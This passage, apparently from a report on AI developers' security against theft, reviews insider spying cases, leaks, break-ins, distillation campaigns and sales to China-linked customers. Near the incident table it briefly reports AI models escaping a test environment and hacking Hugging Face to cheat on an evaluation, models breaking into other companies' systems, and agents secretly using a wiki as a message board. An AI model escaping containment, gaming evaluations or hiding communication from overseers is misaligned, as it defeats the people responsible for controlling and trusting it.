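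Prosecutors also say that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and son left the country, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. At a hearing on 24 November, Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept him in jail as a flight risk, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete, Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging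 OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

No public source reports what, if anything, the recorder captured. OpenAI's security team could not read the encrypted card. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company has seen no sign that anyone improperly took weights, source code or customer data. This is only modestly reassuring, because the conversation is the most valuable thing in an executive meeting room.

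OpenAI's controls partly failed and partly worked, whoever planted the device. Someone used hardware costing $13.99 to bug a room where executives discussed the company's secrets, more than a year after OpenAI had hired its FBI veteran and tightened office security. But the company found the device in about two days and had camera footage to study. An evaluator should find out whether the door had a lock that recorded who opened it, and whether staff found the recorder during a planned search or by luck. Locks and regular searches are cheap, so having neither would count against OpenAI more than the bug itself does.

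The hiring records would be worth seeing too. In *Espionage Comes For AI*, Bhutia (2026) writes that Alfozan had previously worked at Meta and was a venture partner at a Riyadh firm whose partners include a Saudi prince. Bhutia rightly adds that these ties don't prove he was acting for a government, and many engineers have roles at investment firms. But a developer that fears foreign states should ask all its staff to declare outside roles, and should know about this one. Whether OpenAI asked is not public.

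Any developer in San Francisco could have foreseen that an insider might work for a foreign government. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with using their access to collect information about users for Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. A jury convicted one in 2022, and the other had left the country.

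### Applicants under false names

Some infiltrators try to get hired. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees. The first warning is unusually specific because it reports something that has already happened, and Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to invent it.

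An ordinary background check can miss an applicant with a stolen identity, because the identity may belong to a real person with a clean record. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 admitted that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and who had passed four video interviews and a background check. Most North Koreans who do this seem to want the salary, but the same method would work for someone who wanted to steal model weights. Developers can prevent this by meeting new employees in person and comparing them with their documents before giving them a laptop. A developer that has described this threat to investors and still hires people it has never met would be failing one of the least expensive tests of whether its security matches its stated fears.

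Nobody knows how many spies the developers employ. Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claims to be "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one person's opinion, but it is more plausible than it sounds. If one employee in 2,000 were a spy, a company of 5,000 would have about a 92% chance of employing at least one. A developer that takes this risk seriously should assume that a spy has already got in and put most of its effort into limiting what any one person can access.

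Developers can't count on the government to find these people. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. This partly excuses companies that miss a professional spy, but it also makes their own controls more important.

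### What a sincere developer can't do

American law forbids most employers to choose staff by national origin, so a developer that fears China generally can't refuse to hire people born there. The law also restricts discrimination by citizenship. It allows exceptions mainly where another law or a government contract requires them. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum. The company said export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025. Most private employers also may not use lie detectors to screen applicants, though intelligence agencies routinely do. A developer can still ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about debts, second jobs and dealings with foreign officials. An evaluator should check whether it does, and shouldn't treat the absence of a nationality test as a shortfall.

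A ban would also badly damage the companies it was supposed to protect. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Driving such people away can help the rival directly. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom it suspected of communism. After five years under restrictions he left for China, where he led its missile programme.

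Companies cannot give their staff government clearances. An agency sponsors a clearance for someone who needs classified information, and a private model's weights are not classified. Most foreign citizens can't get one. Some of the developers' employees hold clearances for government contracts, but these may not be the people who can copy the weights. These limits give a sincere company a good reason to fall short of the vetting that SL5 requires. Such a company should be asking for help, as Anthropic did in March 2025 when it recommended faster clearances for people in the industry and classified channels between developers and intelligence agencies. The request is better evidence of concern about theft than another warning about China, because officials who granted it would learn more about Anthropic's weaknesses.

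The same controls can also catch whistleblowers. A system that flags an employee for copying documents about security failures doesn't show whether the documents are meant for the Chinese government or a regulator. Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the difference. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI's stated reason was the leak of a planning document to outside researchers, but that the company had earlier objected to a memo to the board calling its security inadequate. By this account, the human resources department also called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to the dismissal.

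If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished someone for taking its stated fear seriously, which would be stronger evidence of insincerity than almost any missing security measure. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary rule about confidential documents. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct. A developer can make such disputes rarer by giving staff a protected way to report security problems to the board and to regulators, and by denying the people who monitor leaks access to those reports. Heavy surveillance without such a channel may increase the risk from insiders by making employees resentful.

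### Staff who move between American companies

Most of the people who carry secrets out of a developer are employees who have found another job, not spies. California, where most of the leading developers are based, has long refused to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. The law still protects trade secrets, but a company can't easily prove which ideas a former employee has remembered. Trading firms elsewhere protect their methods by paying departing staff to stay at home for months, and Google DeepMind has reportedly done the same in London, for up to a year.

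xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied secrets about its Grok chatbot to a personal system after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to xAI, Li admitted at a meeting, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but no court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring staff to obtain secrets. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026, finding that xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let xAI amend it.

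The Li case is more awkward for xAI than for OpenAI. xAI sued Li in the same month that it claimed in its framework that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor. A departing engineer is a non-state actor, and the $7 million involved suggests that xAI thought Li was motivated. If xAI's allegations are right, its security claim was wrong, unless it meant the claim to cover only outsiders.

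OpenAI faces a similar accusation. Apple (2026) alleges in a lawsuit filed in July that former Apple employees at OpenAI have stolen its trade secrets in a "pattern of theft". Apple says that one engineer, who left for OpenAI in January after eight years, did not respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm the return of company devices. These are also allegations, but they show that exit checks work badly if they depend on the goodwill of someone who has already left, so a careful employer closes accounts and collects devices before the last day.

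How much staff moves matter depends on which rival a developer says it fears. If that rival is a careless American competitor, staff moves are probably the main way the developer's methods will reach it, and the developer should be spending heavily to keep the people who know the most. If the rival is China, moves between San Francisco companies still matter, because once five companies know a method, a Chinese spy only has to get into the one with the weakest controls.

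## Interpreting known leaks and break-ins

Besides leaks by employees, a developer's work can get out when outsiders break in, suppliers make mistakes, or the company publishes its own files by accident. These incidents are useful because they test defences that a framework or budget only describes. But journalists use "leak" for anything from a stray draft to a stolen model, so an evaluator has to sort the incidents first.

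### Six questions about an incident

1. **What did the developer lose?** A rival would usually gain most from weights and algorithmic secrets. It would gain less from a product's source code or from temporary use of a model on the developer's servers, and very little from customers' data. When friendly testers stop early, count whatever a thief could have taken.
2. **Who got it?** It might be a foreign state, a hobbyist or anyone with an internet connection.
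3. **How hard was the attack?** The five classes of attacker defined by RAND can serve as a scale. Grade by the weakest attacker who could have succeeded, even if a stronger one did it.
4. **Who noticed?** A developer that catches an intruder itself has working alarms. One that hears from a journalist may not.
5. **Whom did the developer tell, and how soon?** Staff, the board, the police and the public are separate audiences.
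6. **What changed afterwards?** Look for a repair that would stop the same thing from happening again.

The first question rules out many incidents. In July 2024, for instance, an engineer noticed that ChatGPT's Mac application stored conversations unencrypted, as Fortune (2024) reported. This was careless towards customers, but it did not help any rival build a model.

### The forum break-in and the memo to the board

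Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technologies but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI therefore lost algorithmic secrets, though outsiders can't judge how valuable they were.

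OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) reports that they did not tell law enforcement. The public found out from the New York Times in July 2024. The executives had reasoned that the hacker took no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government.

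This is weak reasoning for a company that fears rivals. Whether customers' data was stolen is the wrong measure of harm if the company worries that someone will copy its methods, and a private hacker can sell those methods to a state. Telling the FBI had little downside, and the FBI was better placed to work out who the hacker was. But OpenAI had not yet made theft part of its public case. Altman's article calling for strong security at American AI companies appeared three weeks after the newspaper's story. How OpenAI handled the break-in is evidence of its priorities in 2023, but only indirect evidence of whether Altman meant what he wrote in 2024.

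The New York Times also reported that, after the break-in, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes the worry that a state could have done what this hacker did.

The dates in the two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had dealt with the break-in and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that the memo went first to colleagues and then, after a major security incident a few weeks later, to a couple of board members. One of the accounts may be wrong. If both are right, the memo went to the board members after a different incident, which OpenAI has apparently never described in public.

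Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI cited the memo as the reason he was fired rather than warned, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial that his security concerns led to the firing. Notes from the dismissal meeting might show who is right, and an evaluator with any access to the company should ask for them.

OpenAI may have made security fixes in 2023 that outsiders never saw. The improvements outsiders know about began more than a year later, when Nakasone joined the board.

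### Leaked weights

In the two best-known leaks of language-model weights, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. Meta kept sharing LLaMA with researchers, and that July it released the next version for almost anyone to use.

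In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed copy of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, and that the copy carried a watermark. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal and jokingly suggested that the user might credit Mistral.

Neither leak shows a developer acting against its stated fears. Zuckerberg later argued that companies could not keep models from China anyway, and Mistral published the weights of many of its models. For developers that do fear theft, the leaks still show that one careless partner is enough to expose the weights they share.

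Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. LLaMA's weights leaked and became available to anyone, including Chinese companies, but Meta had already shared them widely. Prosecutors did not accuse Linwei Ding of taking model weights from Google.

### Avoidable mistakes

One of xAI's lapses lasted two months because nobody acted on a warning. On 2 March 2025, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs, the security company GitGuardian alerted an xAI employee who had posted a digital key on a public website. The key let its holder use at least 60 of xAI's private models, but not copy their weights. It still worked on 30 April, although cancelling it would have taken minutes. That day GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which referred the company to the bug bounty programme. The page with the key disappeared a few hours later.

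Anthropic made two mistakes within days of each other in March 2026. It left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. It then released an update of its coding tool, Claude Code, that included the original source code, about 500,000 lines (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026). An outside researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the code on 31 March, and within hours people had copied all of it to public sites (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026).

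Neither mistake exposed model weights. Competitors could learn how Claude Code directs a model and connects it to other software, which might help them build a similar product. But customers already had the finished program, so a determined competitor could presumably have worked out much of this. A developer worried about China could reasonably care much less about this code than about its training methods.

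It is more troubling that Anthropic had a similar leak in February 2025, when it exposed the source code of an early version of Claude Code and then took it down. Thirteen months later, it blamed the new leak on human error and promised measures to prevent another. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, told Fortune that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks that large companies use before a release. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards, but that would mean the safeguards failed to stop the leak, which is hardly more reassuring.

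### Failures at suppliers

A few members of a private online chat group began using Mythos, an AI model, without permission on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps to train AI. According to The Next Web, members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Bloomberg reported that they had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

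The group could use Mythos but could not copy it, so Anthropic could cut them off. The incident still matters more than the loss of Claude Code's source, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over what an attacker might do with it and so needed to prevent unauthorised use. The group got in with a contractor's access and a good guess. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group.

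David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable once about 40 companies, and so probably thousands of people, had access. He also said that if a random chat group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". The suspicion is reasonable, but the group had an insider's help, and even if a spy agency could have got in, that doesn't show it did.

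In May a hacking group called TeamPCP broke into OpenAI by slipping malicious code into TanStack, a free set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and that the hackers took login credentials from internal code repositories. They hit more than 170 software packages that day, so OpenAI was probably not a specific target. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports no evidence that the hackers reached user data or compromised the company's production systems or intellectual property.

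Two days is a great improvement on 15 months. But OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because it was replacing the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine and needed customers to update the applications by 12 June.

### Three researchers and OpenAI's code

An evaluator can learn the most about theft from an incident that did no known harm. In July 2026 three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to find a way into OpenAI. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) says they took over employees' accounts by combining a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a fault in its login system. Through one account they could reach the private repository holding the core source code for OpenAI's AI systems. They proposed a harmless change there to prove they had access,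 stopped without examining the code, and updated their report to OpenAI. They needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

A thief in their place might have taken algorithmic secrets, which a rival with its own chips would badly want. Three people working for three days is also roughly the effort RAND expects of an SL2 attacker, its second-weakest class.

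Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, quotes a more forgiving view from Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan. Fredrikson said that anyone could do this with tools costing $200 a month, but he doubted that OpenAI had been neglecting basic security and thought the same could happen to any company. He has a fair point about the standard for judging defences, because RAND defined its attackers in 2024 by their people, time and money, and AI now lets a small team do what once took a larger one. Defences that would have stopped an SL2 attacker in 2024 may not stop one today. This only partly excuses a developer that sells such tools, since it should know better than anyone what they can do.

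OpenAI responded promptly, says it has fixed the flaws, and paid the researchers $6,500. Its maximum reward is $100,000, but the forum software was outside the scope of the bounty programme, which may partly explain the difference. Still, $6,500 is strangely little for a route to the company's code if a hostile state would spend millions to find one. The public heard about the flaws in September, when the researchers published their account. Such delays are normal because they give a company time to make repairs.

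### The record compared

| Incident | What got out, and to whom | Difficulty | How the public learned | Known response | Bearing on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Design details, to one hacker | Unknown | Newspaper, 15 months after staff | Told staff and board, not the police | Moderate |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights, to everyone | Very easy | The leak itself | Published later models openly | Low |
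| Mistral model, January 2024 | Old weights, to everyone | Very easy | The leak itself | Explained the source of the leak | Low |
| xAI key, March to April 2025 | Use of private models, to anyone who found the key | Very easy | Journalist | Ignored a warning for two months | Moderate |
| Anthropic drafts, March 2026 | Product plans, to everyone | Very easy | Journalists | Closed public access | Low |
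| Claude Code, March 2026 | Product source code, to everyone | Very easy | Researcher's post | Promised new measures after a second leak | Low to moderate |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, to a small group | Easy with a contractor's access | Bloomberg | Opened an investigation | High |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Login credentials, to criminals | Within reach of professional hackers | OpenAI, after two days | Replaced certificates | Low |
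| OpenAI code, July 2026 | Core source code within reach, but testers took nothing | Three people with AI, three days | Researchers, after about seven weeks | Fixed the flaws and paid $6,500 | High |

The ratings in the last column are judgements. An incident rates high if the developer's named rival would have wanted what was exposed and ordinary care might have protected it. The xAI key rates only moderate because xAI's best-known stated fear is of careless American competitors, who would gain little from using its private models.

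The table leaves out some of the year's most alarming events because they were not thefts from a developer. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems during testing, according to *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (Huo, 2026). These are failures of containment, which means keeping an AI under its developer's control. A company could be good or bad at containment regardless of how much it fears China.

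### Carelessness, capable attackers and the response

A successful break-in by a leading spy agency shows very little about a developer's motives, but leaving a working key on a public website for two months is hard to reconcile with a fear of theft.

Capable attackers often exploit simple mistakes. Situational Awareness cites Russian hackers' theft of Microsoft executives' emails as an example of what states can do. According to Microsoft, the hackers got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. A company that blames a "nation-state attacker" may be right about who broke in and still have neglected basic security. The evaluator should therefore check which weakness the attacker used before accepting the attacker's skill as an excuse for the breach.

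What a developer does after a breach is usually better evidence than the breach itself. Its leaders can plausibly say they didn't know about the weakness before the breach, but they know about it when they choose what to do next.

Google is a good example of a company that responded strongly to a break-in. In 2009 Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora, which Lohn cites as background to today's threat. Google announced in January 2010 that it was among the victims. It then spent years rebuilding its internal systems so that being on the office network was no longer enough to get access. The work was expensive, and it was aimed at the kind of attacker that had broken in.

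Nobody can yet judge OpenAI's response to the July break-in by the same standard. Fixing the two flaws was the minimum. A company that feared Chinese theft would also ask why someone could reach its core code through an employee's account on a consumer product, and would separate such accounts from the code.

### Why silence proves little

A developer may never notice that its files have been stolen, because copying leaves the originals in place. Situational Awareness says that states find dozens of secret software flaws a year, and that these flaws stay secret for seven years on average. An operation using such a flaw against a developer in 2024 might therefore not become known until the 2030s.

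Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that China has already stolen a leading model's weights, and only a 10% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft if it had happened. If no theft has been reported, the evaluator should lower the estimate of theft only to about 28%.

People have confidently drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of public evidence. Gladstone AI's researchers interviewed insiders at the leading developers and found what The Washington Times (2024) called "pitiful" protection against espionage. According to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*, one of the researchers, Edouard Harris, described a security official who dismissed worries about Chinese theft because no similar models had appeared in China. By that logic, the strong Chinese models of 2026 would prove theft, but Chinese researchers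 can also make progress on their own. In a passage quoted in Situational Awareness, the investor Marc Andreessen instead assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but there is no public evidence for this.

Officials may know more than the public. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the full version of Gladstone's 2025 study circulated inside the White House. The public version, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), blacks out passages and randomises their length, so readers can't tell how much is missing. Summaries of the study's news coverage also conflict. In the OECD's collection of that coverage, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), one entry classifies the danger as a future risk with no harm so far, while another treats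 the coverage as describing past thefts of intellectual property.

Developers had little duty to report thefts until 2026, and the new rules still have gaps. Most companies keep quiet about thefts when they can. Google said in 2010 that the Aurora hackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, but only a few of them confirmed it.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, according to Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

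The most open company can therefore look the worst. Suppose one developer has 5 serious incidents and discloses 80% of them, while another has 20 and discloses 10%. The public hears of 4 incidents at the first company and 2 at the second, and concludes that the safer company is twice as bad. Similarly, Google DeepMind admitted in its 2024 framework that its security was at level 0 on its own scale, but Aschenbrenner thought that year that it might still have the best security of any developer.

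An evaluator can partly correct for this by comparing only the incidents that became public without the developer's help, since a company's candour hardly affects those. The table lists three such incidents for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. That is too few to rank the companies, especially as journalists and researchers look hardest at the developers that interest them most.

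## Comparing other decisions that help or hinder rivals

Besides guarding its files, a developer can hinder a rival by refusing to serve the rival's companies, keeping its best models private, or not running them where the rival has influence. Each of these choices can cost money, but doing the opposite can give the rival much of what the security team is trying to protect.

A sincere developer needn't pay for every possible measure. It would start with those that hinder the rival most per dollar. Some of these would also be profitable, so an insincere developer would take them too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would ask the government to punish companies that copy their products. Such a request would then be no evidence of sincerity. But if 40% of sincere developers and only 5% of insincere ones would give up profitable customers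 to hinder the rival, seeing a developer do so should raise the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 89%.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company sends it a huge number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The most useful answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a company can use such grades to train its own model through reinforcement learning.

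Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Nathan Lambert builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot, another of the three, obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) this way. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Even at that price, 400 billion tokens would cost only $20 million.

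A rival that can gain much of a model's ability through distillation, by paying for access and training its own model on the answers, has less need to steal the weights. A developer that guards those weights lightly may be exposing little that the rival couldn't get anyway. But distillation gives an imperfect copy, and it works only on models the rival can access. Weights are still well worth stealing when the developer has not released the model generally, as with Anthropic's Mythos. Unpublished training methods are also worth stealing, since a model's answers reveal little about them.

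### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

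Some details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model for free.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six companies immediately commented. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a common practice, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models.

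The ministry is right that distillation is common. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, and quotes Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American developers also face lawsuits over their use of copyrighted work. But Nvidia distilled models that their makers had published, which is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

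The sceptics' better argument is that distillation has limited benefits. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 recorded exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect, though the other two companies took enough to improve their models meaningfully. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, and another company's answers can't replace the millions of attempts a model makes at hard problems during that training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a way to get training started.

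The technology writer Ben Thompson disagrees, arguing that a strong American model can grade those attempts. In the podcast conversation *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand object that a large training run can involve tens of millions of attempts, so using a leading model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. Lambert estimates that distillation gains a company a few months in a specific area. Lambert has an interest here, having distilled other companies' models to build open ones, but the agencies published no estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without American answers. There is much better evidence that companies copied on a large scale than that copying explains China's progress.

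### What developers did, and what it cost them

Developers began responding well before the advisory. Lambert thinks Google probably hid the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic built software to spot suspicious patterns, shared clues with other developers, and tightened checks on the educational, research and startup accounts that distillers most often abused.

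These defences didn't stop the next campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is more than the earlier three companies' total, but each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could make that many, so a usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would have stopped real customers too. Stricter identity checks might have worked better, but they would have made signing up harder for everyone.

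Turning distillers away costs a company like Anthropic almost nothing in sales, since $20 million is about 0.03% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The greater harm is to the product. *DistillGuard* (2026) explains that a distiller's query looks the same to the developer as a legitimate one. A developer can alter its model's reasoning so that copiers learn less from it, but *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that unnatural reasoning is also less useful to honest customers. A model defended this way may still give the right final answer but explain it less well.

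When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model's safeguards against distillation visible but secretly limited the model's help with building leading language models. After an outcry from customers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. It replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

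Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. They also recommended better detection and sharing information across companies. The changes to answers would work only if the distiller didn't notice them, so a developer that followed this advice would risk another outcry whenever it mistook an honest customer for a distiller.

There is little public evidence of what developers changed after the advisory. In October the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers could use the flaw to move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. OpenAI's protection of its models' reasoning was therefore incomplete, though the flaw alone doesn't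 show how hard the company was trying to protect it.

Fighting distillation also makes commercial sense, because Chinese models compete with American ones on price. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable's price. It would be much stronger evidence that a developer fears China if it sold only finished products and ended the API access that distillers exploit. Lambert expects no leading developer to do this, because so many customers depend on that access. A developer that calls distillation a grave danger should at least be able to explain why ending API access would cost too much.

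### Publishing weights openly

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals don't need to steal them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early version. Critics could fairly ask why Meta, which had warned about losing to China, was supplying it with free models.

Meta's open release of its models was consistent with Zuckerberg's view at the time that China would steal closed models anyway, but Meta has since begun to keep its best models closed. Unless it now thinks it can prevent the theft, the change probably has more to do with business than with China.

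OpenAI's case is less clear. In August 2025, it published the weights of two models, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-oss-20b, a year after Altman called for better security to prevent weight theft. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, at least one of those models helped a Chinese company. But OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later and kept its weights private.

Publishing weaker models may also help a developer counter the rivals it says it fears. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash have used China's Kimi models, so a good free American model could reduce dependence on Chinese ones. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing its data or development history. Open release is hard to reconcile with a fear of theft only when the published model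 is close to the developer's best or teaches the rival something new.

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and has warned that the danger multiplies when companies openly release distilled models. This fits its stated fear of China. But Anthropic also earns its money by selling access to Claude, so a company with no fear of China would have kept the weights private too.

### Customers tied to China

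Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other places it doesn't serve. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of it.

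The ban is among the best evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China. The customers could go to a competitor, and no law required Anthropic to refuse them all. A sceptic can reply that the ban also pleased the US government and made distillation harder. Those benefits were less certain than the lost sales, but a company that expected large government contracts might have thought them worth the cost.

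Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned businesses hinders a rival only if Anthropic enforces it. An honest business will leave when told to, but a company distilling Anthropic's models can return through a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. China's Ministry of Commerce complained about such "broad geographic restrictions" in its September reply, which suggests that they cause some inconvenience.

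OpenAI began blocking direct access to its API from China in July 2024. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. This looks inconsistent, since a customer could learn from the same model by either route. In OpenAI's defence, Microsoft had its own rights to sell the models, and a known corporate customer is easier to watch than an anonymous account. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would show whether OpenAI could have closed this route.

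### Data centres in the Gulf states

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The builder is G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. That November, xAI announced a 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia with Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

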